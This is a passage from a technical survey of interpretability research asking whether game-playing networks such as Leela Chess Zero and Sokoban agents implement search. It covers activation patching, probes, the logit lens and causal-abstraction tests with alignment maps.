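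Other methods failed to separate the groups. The networks' accuracy did not predict their labels, whether on familiar inputs or on inputs from 50 to 150 and from 500 to 600. Probes recovered both 2x and x + 1 perfectly from every hidden layer, as expected, since each is a rescaled or shifted version of the input. Activation patterns were no more alike within a group than between groups. The weights differed slightly between groups, but not enough to predict the labels reliably.

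Two experiments with images gave similar results. The networks sorted pictures by a rule that combined a shape's group with other features, such as its colour and size. A network might detect the two shapes in a group jointly or separately. If it detects them jointly, it should be slower to learn a new grouping of the shapes than a rule that reverses another feature. Of 60 networks trained on flat shapes, 29 were labelled "joint" and 24 "separate". For pictures of three-dimensional scenes, the numbers were 20 and 36. Again, accuracy, probes and comparisons of activations did not reveal the difference.

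In the arithmetic experiment, the labels could reflect a real feature of the computation, namely where each network adds its constant. If a network adds the constant in an early layer, the later weights multiply it, so increasing those weights turns 2x + 2 into 4x + 4. If it adds the constant in the last layer, increasing the earlier weights gives 4x + 2. A network that does some of each might get no label. Measuring how much of the constant each network adds in each layer would test this explanation.

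### Whether relearning reveals an algorithm or defines one

Morrison and colleagues also built a tiny network by hand that doubles its input and then adds 2. When they retrained it by ordinary gradient descent, it learned 4x + 2 faster than 4x + 4, as expected. When they used a training rule that also penalised differences between the weights, it learned 4x + 4 faster, presumably because the penalty made the multiplier and the constant change together. The network's label therefore depended on the retraining method, even though it started with the same weights each time.

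They see two ways to respond. One is to trust the evidence from the network's parts and conclude that relearning speed gave the wrong answer in the second case. The other is to use relearning speed to decide which algorithm a network has, even if no parts correspond to the algorithm's steps. Morrison (2024), in *Algorithms for Neural Networks*, defends the second option and accepts that a network's algorithm then depends partly on its learning rule and training data. One advantage of this definition is that it can distinguish 2x + 2 from 2(x + 1) when nobody can find the relevant parts.

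But the definition cannot be right if an algorithm is the procedure a network uses to compute its outputs. The handmade network performs the same multiplication and addition whatever training rule someone applies later. A network whose weights can never change still performs some procedure, but relearning speed could not identify it, as Morrison and colleagues acknowledge. Relearning speed can still be evidence about the procedure if researchers keep the training rule fixed and first check the method on networks whose steps they know.

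Using it to detect search would also require a well-chosen new task. A network that runs minimax might quickly learn the version of Nim where taking the last counter loses, since only one label has to change. But a network that uses the exclusive-or rule could learn it almost as quickly by memorising the eight positions where the winner differs.

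## Look-ahead found inside game-playing networks

The biases of training make some algorithms more likely than others, but they don't determine which one a network learns. To find out what a strong game-playing network computes on a particular board, researchers have to examine its activations. They have done this most thoroughly with Leela Chess Zero, whose move-choosing network learned from the results of a tree search, and with networks that learned the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban without a search algorithm to imitate.

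### How Leela's network learns from a search

Leela's search repeatedly follows a path from the current position into possible future positions. For each move *a* in a position *s*, it stores the network's initial probability P, the number of visits N so far, and the average value Q of the positions reached through that move. It then follows the move with the highest

Q(s, a) + c P(s, a) √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

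Here c sets how much weight the network's initial move probabilities get. Suppose c is 2 and the position has had 100 visits. One move has a probability of 0.6, a value of 0.1 and 80 visits, so it scores 0.25. Another has a probability of 0.05, a value of 0.4 and 10 visits, so it scores 0.49 and gets the next visit. A move with a low initial probability can therefore collect most of the visits if its value stays high.

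As Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) explain in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Leela's network learns to predict each move's share of the search visits and the result of the game, much as AlphaZero's network does. The most studied Leela network has 15 layers and learned from searches guided by an earlier one. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that a later Leela network, trained in a similar way, surpassed the network that generated its training games.

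Leela's network is a transformer with one token for each of the 64 squares. It scores a move using only the final activations at the squares the piece leaves and lands on. This suggested where researchers could look for future moves.

### Three tests for future moves

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) guessed that the network also stores information about later moves on the squares those moves involve. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles that had a single winning first move and a known best continuation. They removed puzzles that a smaller, weaker Leela network could solve, because simple heuristics might be enough for those. They also removed puzzles that the main network failed, because they would not have known which continuation to look for. This left about 22,500 puzzles.

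In one chess position, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The rook move is the third, counting each player's turn separately. If the network looks ahead, its activations on h4 should affect whether it plays the knight to g6.

The first test used activation patching. For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the board, such as adding or removing a piece, that greatly altered the main network's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then copied the activations at one square and one layer from the altered board's forward pass into the original's. In the middle layers, patching the third move's landing square had an unusually large effect. In layer 10, it lowered the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the other squares, excluding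 the altered one and the first move's landing square, the most influential in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would take 50% to 37%.

The second test followed information between squares. An attention head called L12H12 often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's, which in the example would be from h4 to g6. The head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares. Setting only the weight between those two landing squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, and generally had a much larger effect than setting the other 4,095 to zero together.

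Other heads attend along the paths of particular pieces. Jenner and colleagues found 22 that follow knight moves, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In puzzles that continued beyond the third move, they identified the piece that would make the third move and blocked its heads from carrying information out of the square where it would land. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking heads for other pieces had little effect, so the result is hard to explain as general damage to the network.

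For the third test, the researchers trained a probe to predict where the third move would land. The probe used the activations at each square and at the first move's landing square, and reached 92% accuracy after layer 12. A probe trained on a network with random weights reached 15%, so most of the accuracy came from what the trained network had learned, not from the probe. The patching and attention results suggest that the network also uses this information.

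### What the tests leave open

The three tests together are strong evidence of look-ahead in these puzzles, but Jenner and colleagues point out that they followed only one line of play. They did not test whether the network compares that line with others, as a search would have to. The network might just recognise a familiar knight sacrifice and recall that it ends with a rook on h4.

The landing square of the opponent's reply had no comparable importance of its own, which is surprising because a search normally has to consider what the opponent might do. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be obvious in most of these puzzles, or that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look worse. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's piece landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The figure was 47% before selection.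 The results were weaker when the two squares differed.

Because they were selected, the puzzles also cannot show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary games. A weaker network's failure is only a rough sign that a puzzle needs look-ahead, because a larger network may have better heuristics. Blocking the knight, bishop and rook heads gives more direct evidence, since those heads concern the consequences of moving a piece to a square it has not yet reached.

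### Longer lines and competing moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied the same methods to the fifth and seventh moves. Patching the fifth move's landing square affected the first move in most types of puzzle. A probe could also find the seventh move's square more often than in a random network, but its accuracy was low. Cruz concludes that seven moves is near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

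The mechanism depends on the type of position. Head L12H12 matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and the next move lands elsewhere, especially if the line ends in checkmate. L12H17 matters more in longer lines without checkmate. In three-move puzzles where the first two moves land on different squares, no single head has a strong effect. The same arrangement of squares has a similar effect whether it occurs at moves 1 to 3 or 3 to 5, which suggests a reusable mechanism rather than a separate rule for each distance.

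Cruz then tested whether the network compares alternatives, using 609 puzzles with two good first moves to which the network gave roughly equal probabilities. Patching the third move's square in one line often made the network favour the first move of the other line. The network therefore seems to use information about the later consequences of both moves to choose between them, which is closer to search than following one line.

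The experiments still don't show how the network evaluates each line. The probabilities of all moves must add up to 100%, so lowering the probability of one move raises that of the others. Two recognised patterns could compete in this way if each raised the score of a different move. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found more evidence that the network handles candidate moves in parallel. They approximated the layers of a newer Leela network with many small components called features, most of them inactive on any given board. For each of the network's top two moves, they listed the 100 features that influenced it most. On average, only 7% of the features that appeared on either list appeared on both. Switching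 off a feature also affected later features for the same move more than those for the other move. A parallel search would produce this pattern, but so would separate heuristics for each move.

### Puzzles that the network solves and then forgets

Sandmann and colleagues found thousands of positions in which Leela's network does not play the move that its look-ahead favours. They used the logit lens, which shows the move a network would play if it stopped after a given layer. This method switches off what the later layers would add and feeds the remaining activations into the output stage.

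Read this way, the network's playing rating rises from 351 before the first layer to 1670 after 14 layers and 2268 after all 15. The last layer helps a great deal overall, but in some puzzles an earlier layer ranks the right move first and the full network plays something else. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. They found 8,648 of them using the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, but selecting forgotten puzzles instead of solved ones. They also required the full network to give every later winning move a probability above 50% once the right first move had been made for it.

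The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles. The right move is a check in 76.9% and a capture in 77.9%, but the network chooses a quiet move in 68.3%. Nearly half the solutions end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two, which require looking ahead only to the opponent's reply and the mating move.

A middle layer might produce the right move by accident, without look-ahead, if it simply favours checks and sacrifices. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the three earlier tests on the forgotten puzzles. Patching the third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect, and zeroing the one weight in L12H12 again lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. The probe was up to 79% accurate, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. The effects of patching were somewhat smaller, as expected when the network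 already gives the right move a low probability.

These results are mostly averages, so they don't prove that look-ahead produced the middle-layer answer in every puzzle. To test the connection more directly, the researchers took forgotten puzzles where patching had revealed look-ahead and the right move still ranked first after 14 layers. Zeroing the single L12H12 weight knocked that move out of first place in 29.9% of them, so in at least those cases the right answer depended on information from a future move.

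### Why the right move loses

The network learned to match a search, so it might have learned to avoid these sacrifices because the search avoids them too. To check, Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on every forgotten puzzle. On average, the search gave 93.1% of its visits to the right move, and that move received the most visits in 99.4% of the puzzles. If these positions had appeared in training, the loss would have pushed the network towards the solution. They probably never appeared, so the network had to generalize from other positions.

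The researchers suspected that it had learned a general preference for safe moves, which usually helps but conflicts with the right answer here. To measure the preference, Sandmann and colleagues used formulas from an old version of Stockfish that score features such as king safety and threats. For each layer, they calculated how much its favoured moves would change each score:

Δc_l = Σ_m π_l(m) Δc_m

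Here π_l(m) is the probability that layer l assigns to move m, and Δc_m is how much move m changes the score. Earlier layers favoured moves that threatened the opponent, while later layers put more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

They then changed the network's activations after layer 14 so that it put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, this raised the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.4%. With the same setting, the network solved 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. Changing the activations in random directions helped much less.

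This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the forgetting, but steering did more than recover answers that the network had already found. In the general set, the steered network solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Puzzles often reward sacrifices, so a push towards aggressive play may be enough to find some solutions. Steering also made the network fail 129 puzzles that it had previously solved. Sandmann and colleagues don't identify the exact computation that overrides the right move. They found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks, but tested the causes in only one.

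Lin and colleagues traced a similar mistake in one position. White could give checkmate at once by capturing on h7 with the queen, but the network slightly preferred a pawn capture. Its choice changed when they removed White's pawn on g2, which has no part in the checkmate, or switched off the feature that detects this pawn:

| Move | Original position | Pawn removed | Pawn feature off |
|---|---|---|---|
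| Queen takes h7, checkmate | 28.8% | 91.7% | 90.6% |
| Pawn takes g7 | 35.8% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Queen takes d7 | 26.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

They conclude that the network gave too much weight to defence. Removing the pawn also leaves White's queen unprotected, which is a reason to move the queen. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the other capture the queen could make became much less likely.

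A missed mate in two does not show that a network can't look past the opponent's reply, because the network may have found the mate and then overridden it, as in forgotten puzzles. In these positions, someone who assumed that the look-ahead mechanism controlled the output would predict the wrong move. Predicting the move correctly requires knowing how the network combines look-ahead with the other factors that affect its output.

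The Stockfish-trained transformers have a similar design and may also look ahead, but the experiments on Leela don't show that they do.

### Planning without a search to copy

Leela's training does not show whether a network needs a search to imitate in order to learn to look ahead. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, had already trained networks on Sokoban without a search to imitate. Each network controlled a worker who pushed boxes onto targets. It received a reward for progress and a small penalty for each step, but no solutions and no model of how the puzzle works.

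The network keeps a grid of numbers that corresponds to the squares of the puzzle. Before each action, it runs three layers three times and carries the resulting numbers forward to the next action. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of new levels from the easiest set. An earlier network with a tree search built into its design had solved 84%, but it was trained differently, by imitating an expert, so the comparison is loose.

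Guez and colleagues asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that emulates a planner almost perfectly. They preferred to judge planning by behaviour: how well a network handles new situations, how much data it needs, and whether it benefits from more time to compute. This is a reasonable way to define an ability, but it doesn't show what procedure the network uses.

The test of extra thinking time is the most informative of the three. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) showed the network the opening position several times without carrying out its actions, so its internal grid could change while the puzzle stayed the same. Six of these thinking steps raised the success rate by 4.7%. The gains were larger on levels with longer solutions, and the success rate fell slightly after more than 16 steps. Without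 the extra time, the network sometimes pushed the first box onto a target too early and blocked the rest of the solution.

The network also learned to give itself more time to compute. It sometimes walked in a circle before making a push it couldn't undo, and its internal plan changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times. Leela's network can't gain time this way because it uses a fixed forward pass. But extra time could also help a network that uses heuristics, if information needs several rounds to spread across the board. The benefit of thinking steps also didn't correlate with how many positions an A* search explored on the same level.

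### Reading and changing the plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plan directly by training probes to predict, for every square, from which direction the worker would next enter it and in which direction a box would next leave it. The probes were far more accurate when given the network's activations than when given only the picture of the board. Together, the probes' predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. Over five thinking steps, these routes became better predictions of the network's eventual moves.

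To test whether the network used these routes, the researchers built levels with a short path and a longer one, then changed the activations to favour the longer path. Changes to the third layer made the worker take the longer path in 98.8% of trials and a box take it in 80.6%. Random changes of similar size succeeded in 27.8% of trials for the worker and 4.1% for the box. The plans also appeared at about the same point in training as the benefit from extra thinking time, which links that behavioural result to the plans inside the network.

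In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found that on harder, ordinary levels, the network's planned box moves strongly affected its behaviour, but its planned worker moves had only a weak effect. They found no evidence that the network assigned values to several complete plans and chose the one with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that it did not search explicitly.

### Paths that grow from both ends

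Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) described the same network in much more detail in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The network's internal grid has 96 channels, each with one number per square. They identified 59 of these as *path channels*, which store planned movements. For example, a high number for a square in a "box right" channel means the network plans to push a box right from that square.

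Suppose a box on square 1 of a row has to reach a target on square 5, so it must move right from squares 1, 2, 3 and 4. In a simplified version of the network's procedure, the "box right" channel first becomes active at square 1 and at square 4, next to the target. Small patterns of weights then extend the path forward from square 1 to square 2 and backward from square 4 to square 3, which joins the two parts. Other weights let a path turn corners.

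If a wall blocks square 3, the network puts negative numbers where the path fails. The weights that extended the path then carry the negative numbers back along it and erase the last few steps, which leaves room for another route. When there are two possible routes, each direction suppresses the others at the same square, so only the strongest remains. In a level with two equally good routes, removing the weights responsible for this suppression left both active.

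The researchers tested the account by erasing the channels' stored values. Erasing all 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the difference was not just due to the number of channels. The researchers also made the path-extending weights 1.4 times as strong, which should stabilise longer paths. The network, which had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, could then solve a 40-by-40 level. Four other networks trained from different starting weights had the same main components.

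This procedure can reasonably be called a search. It generates partial paths, rejects those that hit obstacles, and chooses between the ones that remain. The earlier study may have missed it by looking for a separate value for each complete plan. But the procedure evaluates paths crudely. Although training penalises every step, the path channels don't record a path's length. The network tends to choose shorter paths because they connect the box to the target sooner.

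Taufeeque and colleagues also call the network a learned optimiser of the kind Hubinger and colleagues described, with the path channels acting as its learned measure of value. This claim is more debatable, because Hubinger and colleagues require the objective to be explicitly represented. Activity that spreads from targets and stops at walls guides the network towards solutions, but it is less clearly a separate objective that the network uses to evaluate each plan.

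The network learned to plan from rewards alone, so a network can learn to plan without imitating a search. Its design, with a grid that matches the board and repeated layers, may have helped, but Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban network of a more standard design. Look-ahead in Leela therefore need not be a copy of the tree search that supplied its labels. Leela may have developed its own way of looking ahead because that helped it predict which moves the search would favour.

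## Whether inspecting a network singles out one algorithm

The experiments on Leela and the Sokoban networks tested for particular ingredients of a search, such as information about a future move. A more ambitious approach, called causal abstraction, is to write down a whole algorithm and check whether the network's internal states behave like the algorithm's variables. This tests intermediate steps as well as outputs, but it does not close the algorithm gap, because more than one algorithm can pass the test on the same network. If the test is loose enough, almost any algorithm can.

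### Swapping one step of an algorithm

Suppose a network reads three Nim heaps and answers "won" or "lost", and we suspect that it uses the exclusive-or rule. It should then combine the first two heaps into a value V and compare V with the third heap. If they are equal, the position is lost. For heaps of 3, 4 and 5, V is 7, so the position is won. For heaps of 1, 4 and 2, V is 5, so that position is won too. The test has five steps:

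1. Choose a variable in the proposed algorithm, here V.
2. Choose the activations that might store it.
3. Run the network on 1, 4, 2 (the source) and record those activations.
4. Run it on 3, 4, 5 (the base), but replace those activations with the recorded ones.
5. Work out what the algorithm would answer after the same swap, and compare.

With V changed to 5 and the third heap still 5, the rule gives "lost". Without the swap, the network outputs "won" for both positions, so it could not produce "lost" if the swap had no effect or if it copied the source's answer.

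This swap is an *interchange intervention*, a kind of activation patching in which the algorithm predicts the result. Researchers repeat it on many pairs of inputs and calculate the *interchange-intervention accuracy*, or IIA:

IIA = (pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree after the swap) / (all pairs tested)

If they agree on 90 pairs out of 100, the IIA is 0.9.

A network may not store V in dedicated units. For example, one unit might hold p + q and another p − q. Copying either unit from another input would usually change both p and q. Researchers therefore use an *alignment map*, a reversible function that turns the activations into new coordinates. Here they would use the map to recover p and q, swap p alone, and convert the result back. Researchers usually train the map to make the network agree with the algorithm as often as possible, so they have to test it on new pairs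 of inputs.

In simple cases, inspecting a network can provide evidence for one algorithm over another that always gives the same answers. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, trained a small language model to compute "(a and b) or c", which is equivalent to "(a or c) and (b or c)". They found a place in the model that behaved almost exactly like "a and b", and concluded that the model used the first formula. That conclusion holds only if the second formula's steps, such as "a or c", fail the same test, because a network could contain the steps of both formulas.

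### Many explanations of one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether these methods give a unique explanation. They trained a network to compute exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Its formula can be written as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a". The network had two hidden layers of three units each, so they could check every part of it.

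They first looked for circuits by removing everything outside each candidate, and found 85 that still gave every correct answer. They then tried to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit.

One unit can have several interpretations because someone has to decide which activations count as "true". Suppose a unit's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are false, 0.5 when one is true, and 0.9 when both are. The unit is an "or" gate if the cut-off for "true" is 0.3, and an "and" gate if it is 0.7. Both interpretations remain possible if the rest of the circuit is consistent with either one.

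The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for units that matched their variables. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), including some for each algorithm.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, at least up to four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. A chess network is far larger but also has a far more demanding task, so the experiment doesn't show how many explanations a chess network would have.

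Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two explanations, so their totals overstate the uncertainty about which algorithm the network uses. Someone who wants to know whether a network searches doesn't need to know which units do it. The test for circuits also compares only outputs, so it has the same weakness as comparing a network's outputs with a chess engine's. The perfect mappings for two algorithms are a more serious problem, because both algorithms passed a test of their internal steps.

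### How the map can do the work

A flexible enough alignment map makes the problem much worse. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that such a map can match any network to any algorithm under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, even if the list is infinite.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
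- At every layer, some setting of the activations would produce each possible answer.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the correct answers.

Suppose a Nim network uses the exclusive-or rule and someone tests it for minimax. Different positions produce different activations, so a map can identify the position from the activations, run minimax itself, and put the resulting labels in separate coordinates. After a swap, the reverse map produces activations that make the rest of the network give the answer minimax predicts. The network therefore passes the test perfectly, even though all the searching happened in the map.

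The proof shows only that such a map exists, and Sutter and colleagues describe it as a form of extreme overfitting. They also tested whether training could find such maps, using a task of completing sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm had one variable, which recorded the order of the names. With a flexible map, the IIA reached 100% on language models with random weights. These models couldn't do the task, so the theorem didn't apply to them, and the map must have supplied much of the computation.

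Training did not always find a suitable map. In a task that involved comparing two pairs of inputs, one proposed algorithm stayed at an IIA of about 50% with every kind of map. The researchers think that even their flexible maps were too limited for it.

### Simple maps

The obvious reply is to allow only simple maps, such as linear ones, which can rotate or stretch the activations but can't run minimax on them. In the experiment with names, the IIA of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy during training, and came close to 100% only when training was complete. A high score with a linear map is therefore better evidence about the network than the same score with a flexible one.

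Some networks store information in ways that linear maps can't separate. Allowing only linear maps could then hide the algorithm that the network uses, while allowing more complex maps could let the map itself perform the computation attributed to the network. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose how complex a map should be.

Linear maps can also be misleading. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model with a unit that records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman but has no effect on the output. A separate direction in the activations controls the next verb, with negative values giving "is" and positive values giving "are". Suppose the unit is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and the value along the verb direction is −0.5 for both.

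A linear map can treat the diagonal between these two directions as a single variable. Copying that variable's value from the sentence about a woman into the one about a man adds 1 to both numbers. The value along the verb direction rises from −0.5 to 0.5, which changes "is" to "are". This makes the model appear to use gender to choose the verb, though it never normally does. Sutter and colleagues found similar false variables in real models on grammar and two-digit addition. They conclude that a high IIA is necessary but not sufficient for an explanation to be true.

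The same thing could happen in a chess network. One direction might correlate with a future move without the network using it, while another controls the present move, and a trained map could combine the two. The main experiments on Leela avoid this problem because they did not train a map. They copied all the activations at a square or changed a single attention weight.

### Further tests of an explanation

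A high IIA is more convincing if the explanation also passes tests that a false one would probably fail. An explanation usually covers only part of a network and implies that the rest doesn't matter, so researchers can test it by disturbing the rest and seeing whether the output changes.

In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) compared more than thirty measures of whether an explanation is valid, using ten systems whose correct explanations were known. One was a transformer built to carry out a sorting program. They also set up six experiments with planted errors, and IIA detected the error in only two. The only measures that detected the error in all six compared the effects of interventions and also disturbed the parts that the explanation left out.

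On most of the systems, about 30 interventions were enough to reveal a bad explanation. But if an explanation is wrong on only one input in a thousand, researchers need on the order of a thousand interventions to notice. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that even their best measure can't rule out a contrived map made complex enough to pass.

A map can also be checked on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues tested a flexible map on sentences with names that were not in its training examples, and the IIA was low. The map had evidently learned something about the particular names instead of a general variable in the model.

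In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used explanations of how a language model works internally to predict whether it would answer new kinds of questions correctly. In one of their five tasks, the model had to say whether a price fell between two limits. The researchers used linear maps to locate the variables it relied on for familiar questions, then made new questions by changing details such as the currency. For each new question, they copied the relevant activations into the model as it processed familiar questions it had answered correctly, and checked whether its answers changed as expected. If they did, the model was more likely to have answered the new question correctly.

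Across the tasks, this method improved on earlier ones by an average of 13.84% on a standard measure of how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. A map fitted only to the familiar questions would be unlikely to produce this improvement. But predicting whether an answer is correct doesn't require knowing the whole algorithm, and two different explanations could lead to the same prediction.

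### Useful explanations that are not unique

Perhaps an explanation doesn't have to be unique. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make identical predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network could likewise accept several explanations.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, defend causal abstraction along these lines. They relate the theorem about flexible maps to an older argument by Hilary Putnam and John Searle. Putnam and Searle objected to the idea that a physical system carries out a computation whenever its states can be matched to the computation's states, because almost anything would then carry out almost any computation. David Chalmers replied that the causal relations between the system's parts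 must match too. The theorem shows that even matching causal relations isn't enough if the map is unrestricted.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the problem with two circuits that each receive two pairs of symbols. The first circuit checks whether each pair matches, then checks whether the two results agree. The second works out the final answer from all four symbols in one step. It also records whether the first pair matches, but never uses the record. The second pair matches exactly when this record agrees with the final answer, so a map can reconstruct the missing check of the second pair from those two values. With that map, the second circuit counts as carrying out the first circuit's algorithm.

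They accept this result as a minimal definition of what it means to implement an algorithm, because the map lets someone control the circuit in the first circuit's terms. But they argue that not every such description is a good explanation. A good explanation should also predict what the system will do on new inputs or after more training, and it is more likely to do so if its variables correspond to states that the system uses.

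This defence explains why causal abstraction can be useful, but it concedes that passing the test does not settle which algorithm a network uses. Under the minimal definition, a Nim network that uses the exclusive-or rule also implements minimax, so the claim that a network implements a search is almost uninformative. The useful claim is that describing the network as a search predicts the effects of new interventions better than other descriptions do.

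### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a way to test whether two networks share an algorithm without first describing it. They create variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect how it does the task. They then check whether a network's activations are more similar to those of its own variants than to those of the other network. Two sets of activations count as similar if a linear map can turn one into the other.

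If the networks use the same algorithm, the variant should be closer only about half the time. In each of n rounds, the researchers make the comparison once from each network's side, and s counts how often the variant is at least as close. The score is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

The score is 1 if the variants win half of the comparisons (s = n) and 0 if they win all of them (s = 2n).

To test the method, Sun and Toneva wrote six programs that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two look for duplicates by counting. They made 100 transformers for each program. Pairs of transformers based on the same program had high scores. The average was 0.43 for pairs based on different sorting programs, but only 0.01 when one was based on a sorting program and the other on a counting program. All the transformers were at least 96% accurate, so accuracy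 would have revealed very little about whether each one sorted or counted.

Researchers could apply this method to search by building one network known to search and another that uses heuristics, then comparing each with a trained network. A high score with the searching network would be evidence that the trained network searches. A low score would be harder to interpret, since two networks might search in different ways, just as the sorting programs differed. The method also requires researchers to know which parts of a network don't matter, but the exclusive-or experiment found many circuits that could each compute the whole function.

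### Testing a network for search

If more than one explanation of a network passes strict tests, this weakens the claim that it runs one exact program more than the claim that it searches. When every explanation that passes describes a search, the claim that the network searches holds whichever of them is correct. That claim is in doubt when a search and a non-search both pass, as minimax and the exclusive-or rule might in a Nim network.

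In that case, researchers can change minimax's labels inside the network, just as they could edit them in a written trace. The only winning move from heaps of 3, 4 and 5 is to cut the first heap to 1, but the same move loses from 3, 4 and 6. Copying the label for that move from the second run into the first should therefore change the first run's answer from "won" to "lost".

The position with heaps of 5, 6 and 7 has three winning moves. Changing the label of one or two of them should leave the answer at "won", while changing all three should make it "lost". A false variable that happened to push the answer towards "lost" would probably not reproduce this pattern across many positions. The exclusive-or rule has no labels for individual moves, but it does predict the result of swapping V.

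Suppose a linear map trained on some positions were used to swap labels on new ones. If this had the predicted effects and swapping V did not, that would be strong evidence that the network searches. If both swaps had their predicted effects, the network might be computing its answer in two ways, or one of the variables might be spurious.

A similar test for chess would be much harder, because nobody knows in advance which moves a network considers or how it scores them. The work on Leela tested the narrower claim that information about future moves affects the current one. The account of the Sokoban network goes further. Strengthening the weights that extend paths had the predicted effect.

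A network may also use an algorithm on only some inputs. In another experiment, Li and colleagues gave a language model ten short statements, such as "John fills a cup with beer", and asked about one of them. They tested whether the model found the right statement by its position in the list. Swaps worked in both directions for only 24% of pairs of inputs, but the explanation worked well for the first three statements and the last one, and failed mainly for those in the middle. Similarly, a chess network could get a low average score on a test for search even if it does search in certain kinds of position, such as those with a sacrifice.
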